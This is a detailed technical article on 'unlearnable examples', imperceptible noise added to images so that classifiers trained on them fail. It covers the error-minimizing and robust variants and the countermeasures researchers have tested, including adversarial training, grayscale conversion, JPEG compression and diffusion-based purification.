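# Unlearnable examples, the data-protection method co-developed by Sarah Erfani: critiques and countermeasures

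## How unlearnable examples work and what the 2021 paper showed

An unlearnable example is a training image with added noise, too faint for a person to notice, that is meant to stop a neural network from learning anything useful from the image. A network trained entirely on such images classifies them almost perfectly but does little better than guessing on ordinary pictures. The technique is a kind of availability poisoning, which means altering training data so that models trained on it perform poorly on ordinary data. Availability poisoning can be used for sabotage, but here the owner of the pictures uses it to protect them.

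Hanxun Huang, Xingjun Ma, Sarah Erfani, James Bailey and Yisen Wang proposed the method in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), a spotlight paper at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. They were worried that developers train models on photographs scraped from the web without asking the people in them. In *Blocking AI to keep your personal data your own* (2021), an article for the general public, Erfani, of the University of Melbourne, gives the example of social media pictures used to train a face-recognition system, which can then identify their owner in CCTV footage. She argues that people have a "digital right" to control their data and should be able to protect it as they protect a house.

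### The rules and the algorithm

Here, the protector is the person who adds the noise, and the trainer is the party who trains a model on the images without permission. Huang and colleagues assume that the protector can alter only their own images, and only once, before releasing them. The protector cannot interfere with the training and does not know which network the trainer will use, so they compute the noise on a surrogate model that stands in for it. In the main experiments the surrogate is ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with eighteen layers.

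The noise also has to stay invisible. Each colour value in a digital image runs from 0 to 255, and the noise budget, the largest change allowed to any value, is 8 (written 8/255). For the larger pictures in ImageNet, a big photo collection, the budget is 16. Erfani says people start to notice the noise at about 16.

What the protector would like is noise that makes the trainer's finished model fail on ordinary images. Stated that way the problem is hopeless for deep networks, because scoring a single candidate noise exactly would take a complete training run. The 2021 paper solves an easier problem:

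min over θ of the average over all images i of [ min over δᵢ of L( f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ], with every entry of δᵢ between −ε and ε

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ its label, δᵢ the noise on it, ε the noise budget, f_θ the surrogate with weights θ, and L the training loss, which measures how wrong the surrogate is. The weights and the noise are both changed to lower this loss, which is why the noise is called error-minimizing (EM) noise. The formula does not include test accuracy, so the collapse in test accuracy is a side effect that needs explaining.

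The algorithm alternates between the two minimizations:

1. Train the surrogate for M = 10 steps on images with their current noise.
2. Hold the surrogate fixed and go through the images. For each one, compute how the loss changes with every pixel value, shift every value by ε/10 in the direction that lowers the loss, and clip whatever has left the budget. In symbols, δ ← clip(δ − α·sign(∇L), −ε, ε) with α = ε/10. Do this T = 20 times.
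3. Count how many of the noisy training images the surrogate still gets wrong. If the share is above 1%, go back to step 1.

Step 2 is projected gradient descent, the usual method for making adversarial examples (images altered so that a trained model misclassifies them), but with the sign reversed. Twenty shifts of 0.8 add up to 16, enough to move a pixel from one end of the budget to the other. A small M also matters because a fully trained surrogate would already classify the images correctly from their content, leaving almost no error for the noise to remove.

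That is the sample-wise version, in which every image gets its own noise pattern. CIFAR-10, the usual test dataset, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, so the protector computes 50,000 patterns. The class-wise version needs only ten, because all images in a class carry the same pattern. In this case, the published code of Huang and colleagues uses a single shift per visit (T = 1) and stops once the error falls to 10%. Class-wise noise is much easier for an ordinary user, who could pick a ready-made pattern for the category of their photo, as the *Unlearnable Examples* project page suggests. It is also more fragile, because a trainer who obtains one original picture can subtract it from the protected copy to get the pattern used on every other picture in the class.

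### Why training fails

According to the authors, networks learn from their errors, so they learn nothing from an image that produces no error. Erfani sums this up by calling networks "lazy learners".

The arithmetic partly supports her. A classifier turns its scores for the classes into probabilities, and its cross-entropy loss on an image is −log p, where p is the probability it assigns to the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the correct class's score is p − 1, which has size 1 − p. That size falls from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99, a fiftyfold drop. The gradients on the wrong classes' scores also sum to 1 − p, and every weight update is a product of these gradients and other terms, so an image that the network already classifies with 99% confidence changes the weights very little. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, later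 found that models trained on unlearnable examples do update their weights more slowly and by less than models trained on clean data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, found the same for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

This explanation is incomplete because the 99% confidence belongs to the surrogate. The trainer starts with a new network whose random weights give the correct one of ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so every image, protected or not, produces a gradient of about 0.9. The network must learn something from the training data to raise that probability to 0.99. If it were learning the content of the pictures, test accuracy would be high.

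Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, identified the noise as what the network learns. They took the noise patterns without the pictures, gave each the label of its image, and fitted a linear model, which only adds up weighted pixel values. It classified the EM patterns with 100% training accuracy, while a linear model on the clean CIFAR-10 images reached 49.9%. The EM patterns are therefore linearly separable, meaning that flat boundaries can divide them by class. On this account, the noise is a shortcut, an easy pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is absent from ordinary images. The network learns the shortcut first, which makes the loss collapse and leaves nothing more to learn.

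To check that a shortcut is enough by itself, Yu and colleagues manufactured one. They assigned each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around the corners, stretched every coordinate into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, shrank the result until it was invisible and added it to the images. The procedure involves no surrogate and no loss, and never looks at a picture. It took under three seconds for CIFAR-10, against roughly an hour for EM noise, and cut ResNet-18 to 13.54% where EM noise cut it to 19.93%. (The size limits differ: the synthetic noise has a cap on its total energy, with none on single pixels.)

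Error-maximizing noise, which is computed to raise the loss, is also hard to reconcile with the original explanation. Huang and colleagues compared it with their own noise and found it ineffective. Other researchers then ran the computation for 250 steps instead of the usual 20 or so, and the noise worked. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, it reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 6.25%, worse than guessing. If noise that raises the loss on a surrogate model protects data as well as noise that lowers it, a low surrogate loss cannot be what makes the noise work. A linear model, however, fits both kinds of noise with more than 90% accuracy.

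The "nothing to learn" idea still fits error-minimizing (EM) noise in particular, because networks trained on images with this noise learn almost nothing about the pictures. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) took networks trained on protected images, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy should rise sharply if a network had learned useful features but misused them. It reached 69.99% with error-maximizing noise, but only 39.56% with sample-wise EM noise and 34.09% with class-wise EM noise, compared with 35.97% for a network with random weights.

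*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) makes the most thorough use of the shortcut idea so far. Its method generates the noise with a linear classifier instead of a deep network. The classifier is trained on clean images, and the noise is then adjusted toward two goals. The classifier should predict the label from the noise alone, which gets 90% of the weight, and the image should contribute little to the prediction once the noise is added. Generating the noise for CIFAR-10 takes 40.5 seconds, compared with about 1,650 seconds for EM noise in the same paper. Training on the protected data lowers ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%. Liu, Chen and Zhang also transferred the noise patterns to other images at random. A network trained on their protected data predicted the noise's label 96.36% of the time, even on test images it had never seen, and networks trained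 on EM noise largely did the same.

Liu and colleagues also propose that unlearnable examples in general work by making deep networks behave more like linear ones. To test this, they measure how far accuracy drops when test images are altered by one step along the gradient, assuming that the drop is larger for more linear models. When half the training data is protected, every method they tried makes the drop larger. EM noise adds 13.37 points to it at the smallest step. This evidence is indirect, because a network can be fragile for other reasons, and the results would look much the same if the noise simply kept it from learning good features.

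In a more telling measurement, they compared the direction of the weight updates that protected images produce with the direction that their clean versions produce. In an untrained network the two largely agree (a cosine similarity of 0.649 for EM noise, where 1 is identical and 0 unrelated). After two epochs (passes through the data), the similarity is zero, and it stays close to zero apart from a fluctuation in the next two epochs. This is what one would expect if the network first learned from the images normally and then came to rely on the shortcut.

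Linear separability does not explain every kind of unlearnable example. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point to autoregressive noise, in which each pixel depends on its neighbours by a fixed rule. This noise protects images even though a linear model fits it at only 39.58%, less well than it fits clean images. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, add that linear classifiers trained on protected CIFAR-10 keep over 30% test accuracy while deep networks can fall to 10%, which would be odd if the noise worked through a linear shortcut. They instead explain the protection by a loss of mutual information, a statistical measure of how much the features a network extracts from protected images have in common with those it extracts from clean ones. Across ten kinds of noise, the loss of information and the loss of accuracy are correlated (a rank correlation of 0.78),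 though EM noise, which lowers accuracy by 70 points, shows the smallest loss of information among the effective methods. The shortcut account seems mostly right for EM noise. It would also explain why Ye and colleagues found that such noise hardly hurts other tasks, such as dividing a picture into regions, since a shortcut to the class label doesn't help a network predict anything else.

### What the experiments found

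When every training image was protected, ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images fell from 94.77% to 19.93% with sample-wise noise and from 94.95% to 16.42% with class-wise noise. Guessing would give 10%. The result has held up, with Zhu and colleagues getting 24.17% when they repeated the sample-wise test in 2026 and Liu and colleagues getting 24.82%. The size of the noise alone does not explain the drop, since random noise left accuracy at 94.11% in Zhu and colleagues' test.

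Noise made on ResNet-18 also worked against networks of other designs (VGG-11, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121), which was necessary because the protector cannot know which network the trainer will use. Huang and colleagues found similar collapses in accuracy on photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-100 and a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. They also tested protecting only part of a dataset and ran a case study on face recognition.

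A serious limit on the 2021 result, however, is that all the networks in the transfer test started from random weights, while trainers commonly start from a network already trained on a large public collection. When Li and colleagues tried this in 2026, a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached 61.82% accuracy on EM-protected CIFAR-10, against 84.10% on clean data, and a pretrained VGG-11 reached 80.90% against 88.39%. Such a network already has good features for animals and vehicles, so it no longer learns the shortcut before it learns useful features.

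The paper also asked whether ordinary data augmentation, the random alteration of training images that most trainers use anyway, would break the protection. It tried Cutout (blanking a square of the image), Mixup (blending two images and their labels), CutMix (pasting a piece of one image into another) and Fast AutoAugment (an automatically chosen set of distortions). The best any of them did for the trainer was 58.51%, with Mixup against sample-wise noise. That is a good deal more than 19.93%, and still far too low for anyone who wants a working classifier. Liu and colleagues repeated three of the four and set EM noise beside its cheaper successors:

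| Training data (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Seconds to make the noise | Flips and crops only | Cutout | CutMix | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 91.45% | 92.71% | 93.49% | 93.87% |
| EM noise | about 1,650 | 24.82% | 23.47% | 29.39% | 48.26% |
| Synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues | 2.5 | 23.92% | 23.74% | 21.11% | 26.41% |
| Perturbation-Induced Linearization | 40.5 | 12.87% | 14.62% | 10.79% | 11.05% |

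The synthetic noise does worse here than the 13.54% its inventors reported, probably because Liu and colleagues limited it to about three quarters of its original strength. It still matches EM noise under flips and crops and clearly beats it under Mixup, and it takes two and a half seconds to generate.

None of these augmentations was designed to counter the noise. Adversarial training, which directly targets faint patterns of this kind, worked much better for the trainer in Huang and colleagues' own test.

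## Adversarial training and the noise designed to resist it

In an appendix to *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on protected CIFAR-10 images. It reached about 85% clean test accuracy, compared with 19.93% after ordinary training. They pointed out that 85% is still ten points below ordinary training on clean images. But the noise accounts for almost none of that gap, because adversarial training lowers accuracy by about as much on clean data. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) measured 85.18% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on unprotected CIFAR-10.

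Huang and colleagues then tripled the noise budget to 24/255 while keeping the trainer's setting at 8/255. This time the noise did reduce accuracy, by about six points to 79%. But they describe noise as imperceptible at 8/255, and noise three times as strong may well be visible.

### Why adversarial training works

Researchers developed adversarial training for a different purpose, to make models that adversarial examples cannot fool. It solves

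min over θ of the average over all images i of [ max over δᵢ of L( f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ ) ], with every entry of δᵢ between −ρ and ρ

where ρ is the training radius. The only difference in form from the problem behind error-minimizing (EM) noise is that the inner minimum has become a maximum. In practice the trainer takes a batch of images, runs several steps of projected gradient descent to find the small change to each image that raises the loss most, and updates the weights on the altered images. A shortcut only a few brightness levels deep does not survive this, since the search can flatten it or turn it into the pattern of another class. The network has to fit something that changes of this size cannot erase.

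Tao and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. Suppose the protector moves every image by at most ε and leaves its label correct. Then for any classifier f and a training radius of ε,

loss of f on the original images ≤ adversarial loss of f on the protected images

The proof starts from a protected image that lies within ε of its original. The original then also lies within ε of the protected image, so it is one of the candidates in the search for the worst loss. The worst loss is therefore at least the loss on the original, and averaging over all images gives the theorem. (Tao and colleagues state it for probability distributions, using the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which measures the furthest that any image has to move to turn one distribution into the other.) A trainer who lowers the adversarial loss on protected data also lowers the loss on clean data, without seeing any.

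The theorem's guarantee disappears if the training radius is smaller than the noise budget, because the original image may then lie outside the search. If the radius is larger, the inequality still holds but may be too loose to be useful. The trainer and the protector must also measure distance in the same way. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, tried adversarial training on twelve kinds of noise and recovered between 70% and 85% accuracy on eleven of them. The twelfth breaks the distance condition because it changes a single pixel per image by any amount, which puts the original far outside any small per-pixel radius. Adversarial training reached 14.41% accuracy on it, compared with 36.55% for ordinary training.

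Finally, the theorem does not establish how low the adversarial loss can go. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in the same paper. Each example has one strong feature, with mean +1 or −1 depending on the label, and many weak features with means of only +0.01 or −0.01, all with a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 weak features, the best classifier is about 92% accurate by their formulas. The protector then shifts every weak feature by 0.02, so that it points to the wrong label. The best classifier for the shifted data is 50% accurate on clean data, no better than guessing. The best adversarially trained linear classifier ignores the weak features and is about 84% accurate. This avoids the protector's noise but also loses the useful information that the weak features carried before the shift.

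The results on real images look similar. Tao and colleagues tested six kinds of noise on CIFAR-10, with both the budget and the radius at 8/255. They did not test EM noise, but they did test a close relative that minimizes the loss of a fully trained network. On the six protected datasets, ordinary training gave between 9.40% and 61.35% accuracy, and adversarial training gave between 82.84% and 86.74%. Adding random noise of the same size during training hardly helped, so searching for the worst change matters.

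The trainer can often use a smaller radius than the theorem requires, which reduces the model's accuracy less. In a separate test, Tao and colleagues measured the noise by its total energy and allowed a budget of 0.5. The best radius was about 0.4 for two of the noises, 0.25 for two others and 0.1 for the fifth. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (2022) likewise reports that protective noise is fragile at radii below its own budget.

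### Robust error-minimizing noise

Huang and colleagues had suggested that a protector could resist adversarial training by building the noise from features that survive it. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) took a related approach based on the training loss. EM noise keeps the loss close to zero in ordinary training. In adversarial training on the same images, the loss stayed much higher, and as the adversarial radius grew, its curve merged with the curve for clean data. The noise makes the loss small at the protected image, but adversarial training uses the nearby point where the loss is highest, and the loss there is still large.

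Their remedy is to minimize the loss at that worst point. Robust error-minimizing (REM) noise solves

min over θ of the average over all images i of [ min over δᵢᵘ of max over δᵢᵃ of L( f_θ(xᵢ + δᵢᵘ + δᵢᵃ), yᵢ ) ]

Here δᵘ is the protector's noise, with a budget ρᵤ, and δᵃ is the change a simulated trainer makes, with a radius ρₐ. The protector looks for a position near the image from which no small step leads to a high loss.

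Noise made this way turned out to be delicate. Trainers flip and crop their images at random, and the noise stopped resisting adversarial training once they did. Fu and colleagues therefore borrowed a technique called expectation over transformation from research on adversarial examples. They replaced the inner maximum by its average over random flips and crops t:

average over t of max over δᵢᵃ of L( f_θ( t(xᵢ + δᵢᵘ) + δᵢᵃ ), yᵢ )

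For each batch of CIFAR-10 images the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Draw five random transformations and apply each to the image with its current noise.
2. For each of the five results, find the worst change δᵃ with ten steps of gradient ascent.
3. Hold those five changes fixed, compute how the loss depends on the protector's noise in each case, and average the five gradients.
4. Shift the noise by ρᵤ/5 against the averaged gradient and clip it to the budget. Repeat steps 1 to 4 ten times.
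5. Transform and attack the protected images once more, and update the surrogate on the result.

Because of the nesting, each surrogate update takes about 10 × 5 × 11 = 550 gradient computations for the noise, compared with ten for EM noise in the same setup. The measured times differ by a similar ratio, with CIFAR-10 taking 22.6 hours on one graphics card, compared with 0.4 hours for EM noise.

REM noise also has a limit that no amount of computing removes. Suppose the trainer's radius is at least as large as the protector's budget. Then δᵃ = −δᵘ is a permitted choice, and it turns the protected image back into the original:

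max over δᵃ of L( f(x + δᵘ + δᵃ), y ) ≥ L( f(x + δᵘ − δᵘ), y ) = L( f(x), y )

If the protector's noise budget does not exceed the adversarial training radius, no noise within that budget can push the adversarial loss below the loss on the clean image. This is Tao and colleagues' argument from the protector's side. Fu and colleagues conclude that the budget must exceed the radius, and they recommend computing the noise for a radius of half the budget.

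Their main results, for ResNet-18 on fully protected CIFAR-10 with a noise budget of 8/255, are these:

| Trainer's radius | Clean data | EM noise | REM noise made for radius 2/255 | REM noise made for radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 20.60% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 22.60% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 25.41% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 46.18% | 35.80% |
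| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 75.14% | 48.16% |

EM noise has lost nearly all its effect by a radius of 3/255, less than half its budget. REM noise made for 4/255 still lowers the trainer's accuracy by 41 points at that radius. This is a clear improvement, but REM noise protects less well than EM noise against ordinary training (top row).

When the noise is made without averaging over flips and crops, adversarial training at a radius of 4/255 still reaches 89.41% accuracy, nearly the same as on clean data. Against ordinary training, this noise protects better than the version with averaging, lowering accuracy to 18.55%, even though ordinary training uses the same flips and crops. The averaging seems to help only when the training is also adversarial.

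Fu and colleagues generated all this noise on a ResNet-18 and then tested it on other networks, with the trainer's radius at 4/255. The protection carried over to a ResNet-50, which reached 40.65% accuracy, and a wide ResNet, which reached 48.39%. VGG-16 reached 65.23%. DenseNet-121 reached 81.48%, against 83.27% on clean data, and on CIFAR-100 it did slightly better with the noise than without. They suspect that DenseNet-121 is poorly suited to adversarial training. That would explain its low clean accuracy, but not why the noise makes so little difference to it. This is a serious gap in the protection, because a trainer with a few clean test images can try several networks and keep the best. Compared with a ResNet-18 trained adversarially on clean data, such a trainer would lose eight points by switching to DenseNet-121, instead of 41 by staying with ResNet-18.

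REM noise protects data better when its budget is doubled to 16/255. A ResNet-18 adversarially trained with a radius of 8/255 then reaches 36.37% accuracy on the strongest version, compared with 84.79% on clean data, and DenseNet-121 drops to 58.70%. But noise of that size is easier to see, and Fu and colleagues found that replacing each pixel with the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood undoes much of the gain. After this blur, adversarial training at the same radius reached 68.70% on REM-protected images and 74.74% on clean ones.

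### What a larger radius does

The main table above stops at a radius of 4/255, half the noise budget. Liu and colleagues compared twelve noises and reported a much worse result for REM noise with the same budget of 8/255. Adversarial training recovered 82.99% accuracy, against 84.99% on clean data. Their appendix lists ten search steps and a step size of 2/255 but no radius. The radius was almost certainly 8/255, because their clean accuracy is close to the 84.79% that Fu and colleagues measured at 8/255 and well below the 89.51% measured at 4/255. That radius equals the noise budget, where REM noise must fail by the limit derived above, so the two results are compatible.

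A larger radius does not explain every result in the 2023 paper, though. Liu, Zhao and Larson also tested noise with a budget of 16/255. On EM noise they got 61.58% accuracy, close to the 64.71% that Fu and colleagues got with a training radius of 8/255, which again suggests that Liu, Zhao and Larson used that radius. On REM noise they got 80.14%, while Fu and colleagues got 36.37%. A likely reason is that the two teams computed the noise for different radii, though Liu, Zhao and Larson also leave that radius unstated. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, accuracy at this setting rises from 36.37% for noise made for a radius of 8/255 to 63.49% for 4/255 and 77.08% for zero.

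If that is the explanation, REM noise has a practical weakness. The protector has to guess the trainer's radius before releasing the pictures and can't change the noise afterwards, while the trainer can then try several radii.

### Noise that aims past the limit

In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) dispute what they describe as the field's consensus on what happens when the radius is at least the budget. The theorem and the limit both seem to settle the question in favour of that consensus. Wen and colleagues' noise creates what they call entangled features, and *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) explains its two versions. Both work in the space of features that a network computes from an image, where each class has a centre. One version pushes every image away from the centre of its own class, and the other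 pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class. Either way the classes start to overlap, and according to Wen and colleagues the images become less useful for training, with or without adversarial training.

This is consistent with the theorem of Tao and colleagues, which bounds the loss on clean images by the adversarial loss on protected ones but leaves open how high the latter is. If the noise brings cats and dogs so close together that no network can separate them under attack, the bound still holds but is too loose to be useful. The protection therefore works very differently from EM noise. There is no easy pattern to learn, and the trainer would notice the problem during training because the adversarial loss would not fall.

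Other designs are closer to REM. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, from 2021, had already proposed a noise against adversarial training. In its experiments, the noise disrupted training even when the protector's surrogate and the trainer's model used different training algorithms. The 2025 survey also lists ASR, a later method based on the premise that the REM objective is inaccurate.

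### The price of adversarial training and some cheaper substitutes

Adversarial training at a radius of 8/255 lets a trainer ignore most faint noise, but it is slow. With ten search steps, each weight update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one. Liu, Zhao and Larson found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took seven times as long as ordinary training on compressed images, which recovers about as much accuracy.

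The loss of accuracy is the bigger problem, and it grows with the difficulty of the task. In Fu and colleagues' tests on clean data, switching from ordinary training to adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 lowers accuracy from 94.66% to 84.79% on CIFAR-10, from 76.27% to 58.27% on CIFAR-100, and from 80.66% to 53.12% on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) reports a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet. A company building a competitive product from large photographs would be unlikely to accept such a drop. So even noise that adversarial training defeats can leave the trainer with a substantially less accurate model, unless the trainer has a better countermeasure.

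UEraser, from 2023, keeps the idea of training on the worst case but searches among ordinary image distortions instead of tiny pixel changes. Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026) describe and test the procedure in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*. For each image, UEraser draws several random combinations of three distortions: shuffling the colour channels, applying a standard augmentation at random, and adding uneven, cloud-like changes. The network trains on whichever version gives the highest loss. After the first phase of training (50 of 200 epochs in their tests), one random version per image is enough. Because these distortions change pixels by far more than 8/255, a protector cannot defeat them just by setting the noise limit slightly above the trainer's radius.

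Dang and colleagues replaced the random draws with a directed search over more distortions. Their framework first trains a surrogate on the protected images until it relies on the shortcut. It then freezes the surrogate and uses gradients to learn which combinations of 17 distortions raise its loss most. The distortions include shears, colour changes and blur, and two penalties keep the picture recognizable. The trainer's network then trains on images distorted in these ways, following UEraser's two-phase schedule.

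On CIFAR-10 with EM noise, a ResNet-18 trained this way reached 80.0% accuracy, against 77.29% when the framework picked its distortions at random. Dang and colleagues attribute the difference to the gradients, but it is small and disappeared on the two other networks they tried (83.09% against 83.21% on a ResNet-50, and 76.91% against 76.78% on MobileNetV2). UEraser, with its three hand-picked distortions, reached 83.88% on the ResNet-18 and beat the new framework on that network for all six kinds of noise tested. The gap was widest with autoregressive noise, where distortions learned on EM noise brought accuracy to only 22.10%, compared with 89.36% for UEraser. The learned distortions evidently fit the one shortcut they were trained on, so a trainer who does not know which noise is in the data is better off with the older UEraser.

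UEraser is not clearly stronger than adversarial training against EM noise. Fu and colleagues had reached 88.62% with adversarial training at a radius of 4/255, although in a different setup. However, UEraser lowers accuracy less on clean data, where the ResNet-18 kept 91.93%, and it needs no extra gradient steps to find its distortions. Dang and colleagues note that it does raise the training time on CIFAR-10 from 30 epochs to 200. They did not test either method on REM noise, so their comparison does not show whether distortions of this kind also defeat the noise built to resist adversarial training.

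## Cleaning the images with grayscale, JPEG compression and diffusion models

Adversarial training and UEraser change how the network trains. A trainer can instead process the protected images before training, which is called purification. Two of the simplest methods, grayscale conversion and JPEG compression, are standard features of photo software. In *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, Liu and colleagues showed that they undo most of the protection that twelve kinds of noise give to small images.

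### Why grayscale removes one noise and JPEG another

Which tool works depends on how long the protector trained the surrogate, because networks tend to fit broad, smooth patterns first and fine detail later. EM and REM noise come from barely trained surrogates, so they consist of smooth patches that differ strongly between the red, green and blue channels. Noise from a fully trained surrogate is fine-grained. Liu and colleagues checked this by computing noise on surrogates trained for 1, 2, 3, 30 and 60 epochs, and the noise became finer with more training.

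Grayscale conversion replaces the three colour values of a pixel with one brightness value, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. If the noise adds 8 to red and subtracts 4 from green, the brightness changes by 0.299 × 8 − 0.587 × 4 ≈ 0.04 levels, which rounding to a whole number will almost always erase. But if the noise adds 8 to all three channels, the brightness rises by 8 and grayscale removes none of the noise. EM noise seems to depend on the differences between channels, because copying the red channel into the other two brought accuracy up to 86.60% even though it keeps the red noise at full strength.

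JPEG describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of wave patterns, from completely flat to very fine, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step for that pattern. Liu and colleagues used quality 10 out of 100, where common JPEG software has a step of 255 for the finest brightness patterns. Noise that changes each pixel value by at most 8 can add no more than √(64 × 8²) = 64 to the strength of any pattern. This is less than half the step for the finest patterns, so by itself the noise there rounds to zero. The step for the flat pattern is only 80, and a uniform shift of 8 adds the full 64, which can survive the rounding. JPEG is therefore better at removing fine noise than smooth noise.

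The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 mostly fit this account:

| Noise | Surrogate | No countermeasure | Grayscale | JPEG | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean data) | none | 94.68% | 92.41% | 85.38% | 84.99% |
| EM | barely trained | 21.05% | 93.01% | 81.50% | 84.80% |
| REM | barely trained | 25.44% | 92.84% | 82.28% | 82.99% |
| Targeted noise from *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* | fully trained | 8.17% | 9.11% | 83.87% | 83.31% |
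| Synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues | none | 19.07% | 82.47% | 83.01% | 84.59% |
| Autoregressive noise | none | 13.28% | 34.04% | 85.15% | 83.17% |
| One-pixel noise | none | 36.55% | 42.44% | 82.53% | 14.41% |

Liu and colleagues report an average of 81.73% over the twelve noises, about the same as JPEG alone (82.0%). A trainer who used the better of the two tools for each noise would average 85.8%, but would need some clean test images to tell which is better. Applying both tools every time avoids the choice and gives between 69.86% and 83.09%.

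JPEG compression beats adversarial training most clearly on one-pixel noise, because it blends the altered pixel into the block around it. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, does slightly better than JPEG (85.16%).

The 92.84% for REM noise looks too high. In the same paper, four other convolutional networks trained on grayscale versions of REM-protected data reached accuracies between 66.21% and 77.99%, and two later teams got 75.84% and 66.16% with a ResNet-18. The result for EM noise has held up better, as the same two teams got 92.09% and 89.09%.

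### The limits of compression

JPEG compression at quality 10 lowers accuracy on clean data by nine points, about as much as adversarial training does. Milder compression lowers it less but leaves more of the noise. At quality 90, clean accuracy is 93.06%, but a network trained on EM-protected images reaches only 21.98%. Light compression, such as a website might apply to an uploaded photo, would therefore leave EM noise effective.

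Larger images are harder to clean. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, training on clean data gave 62.04% accuracy. The better tool raised accuracy from 31.52% to 49.88% for EM-protected data and from 11.12% to 44.70% for REM-protected data.

Doubling the noise budget to 16/255 may also help the protector, but the paper's figures conflict. In one table, EM noise of this size limits accuracy to 60.85% with grayscale and 63.44% with JPEG. In another, which seems to use the same setting, the figures are 80.60% and 84.32%. Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

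They also considered a protector who expects compression. They put grayscale conversion, JPEG or both inside the loop that computes EM noise, so that the noise would keep the surrogate's loss low even after compression.

| EM noise adapted to | Noise budget | No countermeasure | Grayscale | JPEG | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8/255 | 21.05% | 93.01% | 81.50% | 83.06% |
| Grayscale | 8/255 | 17.81% | 16.60% | 76.71% | 74.16% |
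| JPEG | 8/255 | 17.11% | 89.18% | 83.11% | 82.85% |
| Both | 8/255 | 48.93% | 46.29% | 69.48% | 66.26% |
| Both | 16/255 | 19.71% | 22.68% | 28.94% | 30.51% |

Noise adapted to grayscale conversion fully withstands it, so the trainer has to use JPEG compression instead. Adapting the noise to JPEG fails. Adapting it to both, within the usual limit on its size, weakens the noise so much that it barely halves accuracy even when the trainer doesn't clean the images.

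Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptive noise is not an ideal defence and say that the results at 16/255 follow the same pattern, but the last row does not. At this larger budget, noise adapted to both tools keeps accuracy at or below about 30%, however the trainer uses them. This noise is easier to see, and adversarial training might still remove it, but compression alone is no longer enough. The same adaptation made the synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues ineffective, leaving accuracy at 93.01% without any countermeasure.

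### AVATAR

Erfani, one of the inventors of unlearnable examples, also co-developed the next countermeasure, AVATAR. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023) argue in *The Devil's Advocate* that unexploitable data "might only be an illusion". AVATAR cleans images with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn random noise into realistic pictures by removing a little noise at a time.

AVATAR processes each protected image as follows:

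1. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add random Gaussian noise: x_t* = √α · x̃ + √(1 − α) · ε. Here x̃ is the protected image, ε is the random noise, and α falls as the chosen step t* rises.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from step t* to zero. At each step the model estimates which small change would make the picture more like the images it trained on, makes that change, and adds a little fresh noise.
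3. Store the result with the original label.

The trainer then trains any network on the stored images as usual. Dolatabadi and colleagues usually set t* to 100. On the standard schedule of 1,000 steps, the random noise at step 100 has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, five times the usual limit on the protective noise. This overwhelms the protective noise but leaves the main shapes visible, and the model regenerates the detail. With a much larger t*, it would regenerate the object as well, and the picture might no longer match its label.

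The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 before and after cleaning:

| Dataset | Clean data | EM noise | REM noise | Targeted noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.50% | 24.85% → 90.95% | 20.50% → 88.49% | 7.86% → 90.71% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.29% | 9.13% → 93.84% | 11.55% → 88.51% | 65.97% → 93.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.01% | 2.05% → 65.73% | 10.88% → 64.88% | 14.10% → 64.99% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 80.05% | 1.78% → 72.84% | 13.28% → 39.79% | 9.14% → 76.52% |

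On EM-protected CIFAR-10, grayscale still did slightly better in the same tests (92.09%). AVATAR's advantage is that the trainer does not have to know which noise is in the data. Across seven kinds of noise on CIFAR-10, its results ranged from 85.69% to 91.57%, compared with 69.03% to 85.03% for JPEG and 9.57% to 92.09% for grayscale.

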